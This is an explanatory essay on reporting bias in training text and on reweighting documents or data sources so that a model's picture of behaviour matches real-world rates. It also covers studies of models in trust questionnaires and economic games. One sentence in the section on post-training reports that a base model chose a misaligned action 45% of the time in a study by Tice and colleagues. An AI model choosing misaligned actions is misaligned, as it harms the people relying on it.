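These results show that models get many real rates wrong, but not that the training text causes the errors. Plečko and colleagues had no counts of how often the training text depicts marijuana use at 16, so a wrong answer could come from a skewed corpus, too little text on the subject, or trouble expressing a rate as a probability. The arrest questions are also about the sex and race of people arrested for each crime, not how common the crime is. The corpus could greatly over-represent murder and still show the correct share of men among people arrested for it.

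### Distrustful in questionnaires, cooperative in games

A model that learns from a corpus that over-reports cruelty might produce answers that reflect a low opinion of people. To test for this, Ni, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of LLM's Philosophies of Human Nature*, adapted a scale that psychologists have used for decades to measure people's attitudes to human nature, and gave it to language models. The models' answers showed a general lack of trust in people on the scale's six dimensions, and more capable models showed less trust than weaker ones.

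Crime-filled text could explain the low scores, but so could other things. People underestimate each other's honesty, as the Toronto residents did about lost wallets, and a model that repeats such opinions would score low however many crimes its corpus described. The trend with capability is also hard to explain by the frequency of crime in text alone. In the colour tests, larger models moved away from the skew in text and towards the truth. If they did the same with human nature, their growing distrust would be accurate, which the wallet experiments give little reason to think. More likely, whatever improves larger models' answers about the colour of carrots does not improve their judgements of character, or the distrust comes from something other than the frequency of events in text.

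*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of studies that compare models with people in economic games, finds that models tend to be fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to the strategy that game theory recommends. In one study it covers, by Brookins and DeBacker (2023), GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-off prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. Mei and colleagues (2024) compared models with a large body of human data on several games. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports their finding that the models were more cooperative and altruistic than the median person.

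Mei and colleagues also report that a randomly picked model choice was, on average, more probable under the human distribution than a randomly picked human choice. A model can achieve this while getting the frequencies wrong. Suppose that 60% of people cooperate and 40% defect. A model that always cooperates scores 0.6 every time, while a randomly picked human scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average. The model scores higher even though it never defects. Similarly, a real model's choices tend to form one cluster, while human choices form several.

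Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested whether models react to circumstances as people do. They had five small open models play 100 rounds, with "blue" and "yellow" in place of "cooperate" and "defect" so that the models would not recognise the game. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, people had cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when the partner kept changing. Qwen cooperated in every round with both fixed and changing partners, and Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88% when partners changed. Phi, unlike people, cooperated more with changing partners, rising from 28% to 50%. This is a small student project with one run per model and condition, so the individual figures could easily change if the test were repeated. The large gap between models and people with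 changing partners is harder to dismiss, because several models cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people.

Not all models over-cooperate, however. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) put nine open models in the place of people in a large experiment where each player chooses one action against several neighbours. Cooperation varied widely between the models. The one closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4, cooperated less than people in three of four conditions. On the regular grid, for example, it cooperated 29% of the time, against 37% for people. Its players also differed less from one another, with a standard deviation between individuals of 0.07 on the grid, against 0.17 for people, so the simulated population had fewer consistent cooperators and fewer free-riders.

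A model can be both distrustful and cooperative because a trust questionnaire measures how it describes other people, while a game measures how it acts. A person with a low opinion of strangers may still treat them well on principle, so a cooperation rate can't show whether someone expects kindness in return. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained a model on text about exploitative users. It scored low on a trust questionnaire, yet sent unfamiliar players more money than the original model did. A second model did not show the same pattern.

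The instructions in these games blur the distinction further. Gao and Raffo told each model that it was "a human decision-maker" and also that it should maximise its points. A model that follows the first instruction is predicting what a person would do. If it mostly ignores that instruction and plays as the helpful assistant its developer trained, its choices measure the assistant's own behaviour. An answer of "B" or "Y" doesn't show which of these happened, so a rate of 88% could be a bad estimate of human cooperation or an accurate record of how Gemma treats others.

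### How much post-training changes

Post-training rewards a model for being helpful and agreeable, which could make it cooperative whatever its corpus contained. Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it is a way to check this. Teo (2026) made this comparison in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models played a game in which four players each decide, over ten rounds, how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so the group gains from it but the giver loses.

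The assistants gave more than the base models in the first round and also in the second half of the game, when the difference was about 8% of the possible range, or 1.6 tokens. People typically start by giving around half, then give less as they see others holding back, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. Post-training accounts for part of the generosity, but the failure to adjust to other players does not appear to depend on it.

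Other kinds of training can make models less cooperative. Teo cites studies in which models trained to reason at length before answering contributed less to the common pot than ordinary assistants, and a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which cooperation varied 48-fold across 25 models. Developers do not all use the same corpus, but they draw on much the same web, so differences in their text seem unlikely to explain such a wide range. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that models altered to remove the trained habit of refusing requests cooperated at different rates from the originals, even though both versions had the same pretraining.

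Post-training could also lower the trust scores, since it often trains models to recognise people who want help with something harmful. Ni and colleagues' result can't separate this effect from that of training on text about crime.

Knowledge of population statistics seems less sensitive to assistant training. Plečko and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found no consistent difference, with some scores rising and others falling. If that holds more widely, a model's statements about how often people do something are better evidence about pretraining than the model's own conduct. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 had no assistant training, so such training can't explain their results on breathing and murder, or those of the small models on colour.

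Paik and colleagues and Liu and colleagues could compare the world, the text and the model because colours are easy to count in all three. No study appears to have done this for kind or cruel acts. For AI systems, Tice and colleagues' base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, a rate unaffected by post-training, but there is no matching count of how often AI systems in the training text behaved badly when they had the same choice.

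## How are weights calculated when each document is sorted by the behaviour it shows?

Lost wallets can illustrate each step of a frequency-based scheme. Suppose a corpus has many passages about clerks with a lost wallet, the owner gets it back in 70% of them, and the real rate is 40%. The developer would proceed as follows:

1. Choose the situation, here a clerk with a lost wallet, and list the behaviours that can follow. Each passage has to show exactly one of them, so "keeps it" must also cover the clerk who puts the wallet in a drawer and forgets about it.
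2. Label each passage with the behaviour it depicts. Passages that only mention, condemn or recommend an act stay outside the scheme, with a weight of 1. A web corpus is too large for people to read, so a classifier has to do the labelling.
3. Estimate the corpus frequency of each behaviour, here 0.7 for returning the wallet and 0.3 for keeping it.
4. Find the world frequencies, here 0.4 and 0.6.
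5. Divide the world frequency by the corpus frequency. A passage with a returned wallet gets a weight of 0.4/0.7 = 0.57, and a passage with a kept wallet gets 0.6/0.3 = 2.
6. Apply the weights in training.

In every 100 passages, the 70 with honest clerks now count as 40 and the 30 with dishonest clerks count as 60. The best prediction of the chance that a clerk is honest therefore falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The total weight is still 100, so the scheme changes how often clerks are honest in lost-wallet stories, but not how much of the corpus is about lost wallets.

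*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) describes two common ways to apply the weights. One is to multiply the loss on each example by its weight, so that a passage with a kept wallet moves the model's parameters 3.5 times as strongly as one with a returned wallet. The other is to resample, drawing passages at rates proportional to their weights. The developer might keep all 30 passages with a kept wallet and a random 20 of the 70 with a returned one, so that returned wallets again make up 40%. Resampling reduces the compute needed for training but discards 50 passages. Experiments are needed to determine whether a large network ends up at the intended frequency under either method.

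### Why the weighted average comes out right

Let *q*(*b*) be the share of passages that show behaviour *b*, and *p*(*b*) its share in the world. Let *F*(*b*) be the model's average loss on the passages that show *b*. The weighted average loss over the whole set is the sum over all behaviours of

*q*(*b*) × [*p*(*b*)/*q*(*b*)] × *F*(*b*) = *p*(*b*) × *F*(*b*).

The corpus frequency cancels, leaving the average loss over an imaginary corpus in which each behaviour appears at its world frequency. Minimising the weighted loss is therefore the same as training on that corpus. The same argument works for any quantity in place of the loss.

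One of the two conditions for this weighting is that every behaviour that occurs in the world must also occur in the corpus. Owen (2018) requires this in his version of the proof, in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides on this kind of weighting. If nobody has written about a behaviour, there are no passages to weight, and its share of the total is missing. Reporting bias makes this a real risk for the most ordinary behaviour.

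The passages that show a behaviour must also be typical of it. *Learning under Target Shift* (Liu and Guo, 2026) uses the example of hospitals where a disease is more or less common but causes the same symptoms everywhere, so one hospital's records can be adapted to another using only the ratio of disease rates. Text about behaviour is unlikely to meet this condition. A newspaper that reports a returned wallet probably chose the story because the wallet held thousands in cash. Weighting such reports correctly would match how often people return wallets, but the wallets in the data would still hold far more cash than is typical. To fix that, the developer would have to divide the class further, for instance by the amount in the wallet, and find how often each part occurs in the world.

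### Why the situation has to be fixed first

The formula gives absurd results if no situation is chosen. Shwartz and Choi compiled figures for 20 things that people do or undergo. Putting these figures straight into the formula gives breathing a weight of 69 and being murdered a weight of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. All 2.8 million appearances of "murdered" in Google's table would then together count as 0.00015 of a single appearance.

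Like murder, getting married and being born get very small weights (about 10⁻⁷ and about 5 × 10⁻⁹), while blinking gets 184. The arithmetic is correct, since a complete record of human activity would be mostly thinking, breathing and blinking. But a model trained on such a record would learn almost nothing about crime and little about weddings.

The problem comes from comparing murder with everything else people do. A language model predicts what comes next in a particular context, which doesn't require that comparison. In a crime report, the useful comparison is with other crimes. In the counts Dailey and Wenger published from six American newspapers, murders were 34% of the crime stories and 0.38% of the crimes. A murder story then gets a weight of about 0.011, and a burglary story gets 3.4. This weight for murder is 200 million times as large as the one from the list of 20 actions.

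The developer still has to decide how narrowly to define the situation. If it is a violent crime instead of any crime, the same counts give a murder story a weight of 0.032, about three times its weight under the broader definition. A sensible rule would be to define the situation by what the text has revealed just before the behaviour, since that is the information available to the model. However, narrower situations leave fewer passages to count and may lack official statistics.

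### What unequal weights cost

Weighting wastes some of the data, because passages with a low weight contribute little. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same statistical precision. If example *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, Owen gives it as

(Σ*w*ᵢ)² / Σ*w*ᵢ²,

which equals the actual number of examples when all the weights are the same and is smaller otherwise.

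Take an invented set of 100,000 passages about quarrels, some of which end in harm. In one case the text over-reports harm tenfold, and in the other it under-reports harm tenfold:

| | Harm over-reported | Harm under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share in the text | 30% | 3% |
| Harmful share in the world | 3% | 30% |
| Weight of a harmful passage | 0.1 | 10 |
| Weight of any other passage | 1.386 | 0.722 |
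| Effective sample size | about 74,000 | about 28,500 |

Both corrections change the frequency of harm by a factor of ten, but correcting under-reported harm effectively loses nearly three times as much of the data. When harm is under-reported, 3,000 passages supply 30% of what the model learns about quarrels, and any peculiarity in them counts ten times as much. When harm is over-reported, the increase is spread over the 70,000 other passages, whose weights rise by only 39% each.

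The effective sample size can never be less than the number of examples divided by the largest weight. This guarantees an effective sample of at least 72,000 passages when harm is over-reported, but only 10,000 when it is under-reported. Owen gives an extreme example from a simulation of project delays, in which badly chosen weights reduced 10,000 simulated projects to an effective sample of 4.9 and a single project carried 43% of the total weight.

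Discarding text is a reasonable alternative to weighting when the aim is to make a behaviour rarer. If the developer keeps every harmless passage and a random 7% of the harmful ones, about 72,000 passages remain, 3% of them harmful. This set is almost as good as the weighted one and takes less compute to train on. When harm is under-reported, the developer would have to discard harmless passages instead, and only 10,000 passages would remain.

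It is therefore easier to reduce the weight of passages about murder than to increase the weight of passages showing ordinary decency. This is a difficulty for the proposal, because writers tend to leave decency out. However, the effective sample size is only a rough guide to training. The formula treats the weights as unrelated to the quantity being averaged, and Owen points out that in practice they are related. Here the weight depends on the behaviour, and the behaviour surely affects how hard a passage is to predict.

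### How often training can repeat the same text

With weights of 10 for harmful passages and 0.722 for the rest, each harmful passage counts about 14 times as much as a harmless one. A developer who resamples without discarding anything would have to show the model each harmful passage about 14 times for each time they show it a harmless one.

Early language models mostly saw each document once. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), work by Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023 established a widely cited limit of about four epochs (passes through the data), beyond which repetition brings diminishing returns. That limit applies when the whole corpus repeats, whereas a reweighted corpus repeats only the rare text.

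Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this case in more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. They mixed a small set of text, such as German or mathematics, into abundant general text. They could use the scarce text up to 15 or 20 times before the model's predictions on new text of that kind got worse, so fourteen repetitions would be within this range. The general text apparently keeps the model from memorising the repeated part.

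Other results are less favourable. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) mixed high-quality text with web text and found that about five repetitions worked best for mathematics, and fewer for Wikipedia, code and medical text. Repeated text made up much more of their training data than in many of Sedova and colleagues' runs, which may explain some of the difference. In the experiments behind *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), the loss started to rise, rather than levelling off, when a target domain was repeated too often.

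Repeating documents can also damage what the model learns from the rest of its training data. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted 10% of training to repeated documents and varied the number of documents and how often each appeared. An intermediate number of repetitions did the most damage. For their largest model, with 344 million parameters, this was about 155 repetitions, at which the model did no better on general text than one trained without repetition using two thirds of the computing power.

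That is far more than 14, but the worst number fell as models grew, from about 1,400 for a model a tenth of the size. If the trend continued, it would be about eight for a model with seven billion parameters. But that model is 20 times larger than any Chudnovsky and colleagues tested, and they warn against using the trend for exact predictions at large sizes. Li and colleagues found that larger models tolerate slightly more repetition if total training text grows in step with the model. The two results may be compatible, because Li and colleagues' best numbers come from tests on the repeated kind of text, not on text in general. But a developer can't tell from these results how often a frontier model's training data could safely repeat stories about honest clerks.

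Whether repetition helps also depends on what it is compared with. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) distinguishes between comparing repeated training with a single pass over the same text and comparing it with the same amount of fresh text. Repetition may be better than a single pass and still be much worse than fresh text. For behaviour that people seldom write about, there may be no fresh text to use.

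A better option may be to define the rare class more broadly. Sedova and colleagues compared repeating the best 1% of a web corpus, as scored by a quality filter, with using the best 10%. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the broader selection and 2.80 with the narrower one. By analogy, a developer short of passages about returned wallets could include passages about returned phones and umbrellas. But people may return umbrellas at a different rate, so the developer would need a separate estimate of how often the broader class occurs in the world.

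### When the classifier is wrong

The calculation so far assumes that every label is right, but classifiers make errors. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful documents that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless documents that it does not flag. Suppose that 1% of documents are harmful, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It correctly flags 0.9% of the corpus and wrongly flags another 4.95%, for a total of 5.85%. Only about 15% of the flagged documents are therefore harmful, by the formula for predictive value in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*.

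Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests, and they correct for it with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give it as

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is 0.0085/0.85, which recovers the 1% exactly. This corrects the estimate of how common harmful documents are in the corpus, but the developer has to apply weights to individual documents and still doesn't know which of the flagged ones are harmful.

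Suppose that the world frequency is 0.1%, so harm is ten times as common in the corpus as in the world. The corrected estimate gives harmful documents a weight of 0.1 and the others one of about 1.01. Applying these weights by the classifier's labels reduces the true harmful share to 0.2%, twice the target, because the harmful documents that the classifier missed keep their full weight. It also removes nine tenths of the weight of the harmless documents mislabelled as harmful, which make up almost 5% of the corpus.

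Even deleting every flagged document would not solve the problem, because the missed harmful documents would still make up 0.106% of what remained. A classifier that misses one harmful document in ten can't reduce the harmful share by much more than a factor of ten. There is also a limit on how far weights can increase a rare behaviour. Only 15% of the flagged documents are harmful, so no weight on them could raise the harmful share of the corpus above 15%.

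One alternative is to give each document an average of the two weights, based on the probability that the document is harmful. Liu and Guo use a similar identity to estimate weights from unlabelled examples. The average for a flagged document is about 0.87, so harmless documents flagged by mistake keep most of their weight. But the true harmful share would fall only from 1% to 0.88%, so the better solution is to improve the classifier.

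Sorting documents by behaviour would have to be extremely accurate when the behaviour is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations, wrongly flagging even 0.1% of the rest makes about half of the detections false. They therefore write the instructions for the language model that labels the content mainly to avoid false alarms.

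Pinterest's method could also reduce the work of estimating how often a behaviour occurs in a corpus. Every day the system samples posts, favouring those that another model rates as risky, and a language model labels the sample. The system corrects for the uneven sampling by dividing each post's label by the post's chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review. A sample is enough to estimate a frequency, but weighting documents by frequency also requires a label for each one.

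The correction becomes unreliable when the behaviour is rare. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, where 5.3% had a positive rapid test for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. The problem is worse for weights, because the estimate goes in the denominator. If a corpus frequency could be anywhere from 1% to 6%, the possible weights span a sixfold range.

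The estimate can be zero or negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, with a specificity of 0.968. If the model labels fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the formula gives a negative number and the study records zero. In a reweighting scheme, a corpus frequency of zero would make the weight infinite.

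*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) offers a partial solution. It searched police reports of car crashes for harm to pregnant women, which is so rare that correcting for classifier errors across all the reports would be meaningless. The study therefore selected likely cases first and applied the correction only to those. About 78% of the selected reports were real cases. The same approach would suit a training corpus, where a simple search could find passages about lost wallets and a more accurate classifier could then label how each one ends. This can't recover passages that the search missed, and it works only if the classifier's error rates were measured on similar text, since rates from news reports may not apply to novels.

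### Several attributes at once

A developer may want to match more than one attribute, such as what the clerk does and whether the story is set in a city or the countryside. Ideally, the world statistics would give a rate for each combination, but often they give only the totals for each attribute. Survey statisticians then use a method called raking, which adjusts the weights to match each attribute's totals in turn, repeating until the weights match them all.

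Suppose that 1,000 stories consist of 550 city returns, 250 city keeps, 150 country returns and 50 country keeps, while the real-world figures are 40% returns and 60% in cities. The developer first multiplies returns by 0.57 and keeps by 2, which makes 40% of the weighted stories returns but leaves 81% of them in cities. Multiplying city stories by 0.74 and country stories by 2.15 then brings the city share to 60% but raises returns to 41.6%. Adjusting returns back to 40% moves the city share only to 60.1%, and further rounds would remove the remaining error.

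Raking corrects the total for each attribute but keeps the corpus's association between them. If novelists exaggerate the link between living in the country and being honest, the exaggeration remains after both totals are right. This would matter a lot for crime and nationality, because a corpus could have the correct amount of crime and the correct number of foreigners and still link the two far too closely.

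Each extra attribute also makes extreme weights more likely. In the example, the rarest combination, a country clerk who keeps the wallet, ends with a weight of 4.4. Statisticians commonly trim such weights, capping them at some maximum and accepting that the result will miss the target. In the case of under-reported harm, capping the weight at 5 instead of 10 would double the effective sample size to about 57,600, but harm would reach only 17.6% instead of 30%.

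Adding new data can limit the weights without this error. Owen describes a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of the sample from the target distribution. If a tenth of the passages about a situation showed each behaviour as often as it occurs in the world, no weight could exceed 10. A developer could in principle commission such passages, but the writers would also have to make them typical of each behaviour.

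### Two working relatives

Developers have used importance weights on large training sets, but with other targets. In *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) selected documents from the Pile, a public collection of 1.6 billion text examples, so that the selection resembled a smaller target set. They reduced each document to counts of its words and pairs of adjacent words, sorted into 10,000 bins. They calculated how probable those counts were under the target set and under the Pile, and divided the first probability by the second to get the document's weight. They then sampled documents in proportion to their weights, without selecting any document twice. Selecting 100 million documents took four and a half hours on one 96-core machine.

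A general model trained from scratch on data selected to match Wikipedia and books scored 2 to 2.5% higher on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, than models trained on a random selection or on the output of a standard quality filter. Selecting data to match the text of eight specialised tasks, such as classifying biomedical abstracts and film reviews, gave an average score of 83.8, compared with 82.6 for random text and 83.5 for text that experts had chosen. Choosing the least suitable target for each task lowered scores by 6% on average.

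This shows that weighting by a frequency ratio is practical for a very large corpus. But Xie and colleagues matched the vocabulary of Wikipedia, books and task datasets rather than how often behaviours occur in the world, and Wikipedia has its own reporting bias. To match real frequencies, the method would need a sample of text in which behaviours already appear at those frequencies, and such a sample would make much of the weighting unnecessary.

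The closest precedent for weights in the loss comes from image generation. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company filtered violent and sexual pictures out of its image generator's training data. As a side effect, a model trained on the filtered pictures produced almost only men when asked for "a ceo". The filter had removed more pictures of women, probably because the original data more often showed women in sexualised contexts. It reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

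OpenAI illustrates the weighting with a set of pictures, half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. The remaining pictures are two thirds cats, and doubling the loss on each dog picture restores the balance. For the real data, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered set, so nobody had to define the categories. If the classifier gave a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the picture's weight was 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI used a weak classifier so that it would learn broad categories instead of the filter's own rule.

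The frequencies of the two words in the weighted data differed from those in the unfiltered captions by only about 1%. OpenAI reports only that further training with the weights brought the images the model generates much closer to the unfiltered model's on the biased examples OpenAI had already found.

The weights were meant to match the unfiltered collection, including any bias it had. If that collection showed too few female executives, the weights would reproduce the shortage, and OpenAI treated bias in the original data as beyond the scope of the work. OpenAI also changed the filters for the next version, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that making them less selective reduced the bias against generating women. In both of these projects the developers had examples of the data they wanted to match, whereas a developer who wants to match the world has only statistics.

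## Can whole sources be weighted instead of single documents?

A developer can weight whole sources, for example by giving one weight to all news and another to all everyday talk, without labelling every document. The developer still has to know how often a behaviour appears in each source, but can estimate this by labelling a sample from each.

Suppose source *k* supplies a share *w*ₖ of the encounters in a corpus, and a share *r*ₖ of its encounters involve harm. The corpus frequency of harm is then the sum over all sources of

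*w*ₖ × *r*ₖ,

so changing the shares changes the total. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes training mixtures in the same form. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, and each training passage comes from source *k* with probability *w*ₖ.

In an invented corpus with two sources, harm appears in 40% of encounters in news and 5% of those in everyday talk. If each source supplies half of the encounters, the overall frequency of harm is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%. If news supplies 10% and talk 90%, it is 8.5%. To get from the even mix to the 10:90 mix, the developer gives news a weight of 0.2 and talk a weight of 1.8.

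These are shares of encounters, but developers usually set shares in tokens, so they have to convert between the two. If talk covers five times as many encounters per token as news, a corpus that is half news by tokens is only one sixth news by encounters, and its harm rate is 10.8% instead of 22.5%.

### Which targets a mix can reach

Because the harm rate of a mix is an average of its sources' rates, no mix of these two sources can bring harm below 5% or above 40%. If the world frequency were 1%, the developer could do no better than drop news altogether, and harm would still be five times too common. This is a realistic problem because harm is probably too common even in everyday talk, since people talk about a quarrel more readily than about an uneventful meeting.

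If the target lies between the harm rates of two sources, only one mix of them will meet it. For a target of 10%, news has to supply one seventh of the encounters and talk the rest. Adding a third source makes many mixes possible. If fiction shows harm in 20% of encounters, one third fiction and two thirds talk also gives 10%, as does any blend of that mix with the first. The harm rates give no reason to prefer one of these mixes, but a model trained without news would know far less about public life.

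A developer could use this freedom to match a second behaviour, such as helping strangers. But each extra behaviour uses up one free share. With 20 sources, a developer can generally match no more than 19 behaviours, and only if no source needs a negative share. The new mix also changes the frequencies of all other behaviours, by amounts the developer doesn't choose.

Weighting a whole source does not change the ratios within it. The 220-fold gap between the number of newspaper stories per murder and per theft stays the same whatever weight the developer gives to newspapers.

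Source weights also waste more data than weights on individual encounters. With 100,000 encounters, half from each source, reweighting to the 10:90 mix leaves an effective sample size of about 61,000. Weighting each encounter by whether it involves harm produces the same 8.5% rate of harm with an effective sample size of about 90,000, if the labels are right. Source weights do worse because they also down-weight the 60% of news encounters in which nobody comes to harm.

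### How the prompt reveals the genre

The most important limit is that the 8.5% is an average over the whole corpus, while a language model predicts what follows a particular prompt. The prompt usually contains clues about what kind of text it is. A place name and date at the start of a paragraph suggest a news report, while "so anyway, I told her" suggests conversation.

An ideal predictor would combine these clues with the mix by Bayes' rule. The odds that the text is news equal the odds in the mix multiplied by how many times more likely the prompt is in news than in talk. Suppose the opening words are 99 times as likely in news. Under the even mix, the odds of news are 99 to 1, and the predicted rate of harm is 0.99 × 40% + 0.01 × 5%, or 39.7%. Under the 10:90 mix, the odds are 99 × 1/9, or 11 to 1, and the predicted rate is 37.1%. Changing the mix lowers the rate of harm in the corpus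 by 14 percentage points but lowers this prediction by less than three.

The effect depends on how clear the genre is:

| Evidence in the prompt | Predicted harm, even mix | Predicted harm, 10:90 mix |
|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 for talk | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| None | 22.5% | 8.5% |
| 3 to 1 for news | 31.3% | 13.8% |
| 9 to 1 for news | 36.5% | 22.5% |
| 99 to 1 for news | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Source weights therefore matter most where the prompt leaves the genre open. The prediction falls most, by 17.5 points, when the prompt slightly suggests news, because the new mix then changes the most likely genre from news to talk. To bring the prediction in the last row down to 8.5%, the developer would have to cut news to one encounter in 892, and a model trained on so little news might not learn to write it. Weighting individual encounters to bring the rate of harm in the corpus to 8.5% would lower that prediction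 to about 17%, because it also makes harm rarer within news.

A prediction of 37% is accurate if the text is a news article, because news articles contain that much harm. It becomes a problem if the model relies on the same figure when a user asks whether strangers are safe to talk to. That question resembles neither a news report nor a chat between friends, so the mix of news and conversation in the training data might influence the answer more than it influences a story. For a model managing a hotel's lost-property inbox, the relevant source may be business correspondence, so changing that mix could have little effect.

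How closely real models follow Bayes' rule here has to be measured. Kilgarriff and Grefenstette (2003), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Web as Corpus*, warned that a language model reliably predicts only the type of text it was trained on, and cited two studies in which performance varied substantially with the training corpus. The models of that time were lists of weighted words and word combinations, with little ability to recognise a genre. Current models use far more context and should follow Bayes' rule more closely, especially if developers label documents with their source.

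### Counting what people write or what they read

Many mixes give the same harm rate, so a developer needs another basis for choosing among them. One option is to weight each kind of text by its share of the language people actually use. Corpus linguists, who compile collections of text to study language, have long argued about whether anyone can determine those shares and whether a good corpus should match them.

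The Brown corpus, a collection of American English from the 1960s, consists of 500 texts of about 2,000 words each. A panel of experts decided how many to take from each of 15 genres, choosing, for example, 44 news reports, 24 pieces of crime fiction and 29 adventure stories and westerns. Váradi, in *Corpus Linguistics*, knows of no published argument for these proportions. Nine of the texts are humorous, which is representative only if humour made up 1.8% of everything Americans wrote in the year sampled. Nobody knows whether it did, and finding out would require the kind of representative sample the compilers were trying to build.

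Biber (1993) rejected proportional shares even as an ideal. His paper *Representativeness in corpus design*, excerpted in the teaching text *Unit 11 Corpus representativeness and balance*, defines representativeness as how far a sample includes the full range of variability in a population. A proportional corpus would do badly by that standard, because about 90% of it would be conversation and most of the variety is in the other 10%. He added that books and newspapers have influence out of proportion to their numbers. Váradi objects that nobody can measure such influence, so compilers can use this argument to substitute their own judgement for evidence.

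Biber's aim is reasonable for studying grammar, where a linguist wants examples of every kind of text. It doesn't ensure that harm appears at its real-world rate, because a corpus that includes every genre can contain almost any amount of harm.

Even linguists who want proportional shares have to decide whether to count what people write and say (production) or what they read and hear (reception). Kilgarriff and Grefenstette point out that an utterance in conversation typically has one speaker and one hearer, while a newspaper article has roughly one writer and several hundred thousand readers.

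In the example of news and talk, this choice can move the result from one end of the possible range to the other. Suppose people hold 1,000 conversations for every news article, each conversation has one listener, each article has 200,000 readers, and each conversation or article describes one encounter. If we count by production, news is 0.1% of the mix and harm appears in 5.0% of encounters. Counting by reception raises news to 99.5% of the mix and harm to 39.8% of encounters.

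Atkins, Clear and Ostler (1992), also excerpted in *Unit 11 Corpus representativeness and balance*, observe that counting language by how much it is received, meaning read or heard, gives tremendous weight to a tiny proportion of writers. They regard production as the true object of study, but they consider a representative sample of it unobtainable and recommend judging texts by both production and reception. Raineri and Debras (2019), in *Corpora and Representativeness*, report that the contributors to their journal issue who address the question all favour production, partly because it stops a corpus from over-representing the habits of a few individuals.

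Web corpora don't consistently count either production (what is written) or reception (what is read). Many newspapers republish the same agency report, and Kilgarriff and Grefenstette ask whether each republication is a new act of writing. Keeping every copy gives widely distributed stories more weight, which is closer to counting reception, while removing duplicates moves the corpus towards production. In *New resources, or just better old ones?*, Leech (2007) denied that the web is a representative sample of language use in general (quoted in Gatto, *The ‘body’ and the ‘web’*). Leech (2011) later argued that representativeness is a matter of degree.

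Production is the better starting point for base rates, because ordinary people's talk covers more of ordinary life than the news does. But even a corpus that perfectly represented what people say would not represent what they do, because speakers also leave out the obvious. Egbert, Biber and colleagues (2022), in *Corpus Design and Representativeness in Practice*, propose that representativeness depends on the purpose of the corpus. The linguists' shares are therefore only a rough guide for a developer who wants to match behaviour.

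The estimate of how often a behaviour occurs in the world also has to come from outside the corpus. *Unit 2 Representativeness, balance and sampling* warns that if compilers fix the distribution of a feature in advance, analysing the corpus can't show how common that feature naturally is. Similarly, a developer who chose a mix to produce 8.5% harm can't cite the resulting corpus as evidence that 8.5% is the real-world rate.

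### How developers set the shares now

Developers choose source weights to improve a model's performance. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* defines the goal as a mix whose trained model does well on a chosen set of validation text, which is text held back from training. An influential method, DoReMi (2023), works as follows:

1. Train a small reference model and record its loss on each source.
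2. Train a second small model, the proxy, and compare its loss on each source with the reference model's.
3. During this training, raise the weight of the sources on which the proxy is furthest behind.
4. Average the weights over the whole run and use the result to train the large model.

The procedure aims to minimize the worst gap on any source, but the weights can swing back and forth, so the proxy may have to go through much of the corpus before they settle. *DomainPilot* (2026) reports that the whole procedure takes three times as much computation as ordinary training and that DoReMi's demonstrations used only 30 billion tokens.

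Newer methods choose the shares in other ways. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) lists work from 2025 that uses regression to predict performance from the shares, derives the shares from scaling laws (formulas for how loss falls as training grows), or adjusts them during training. CLIMB, another recent method, groups documents into clusters and then searches for the best proportion of each.

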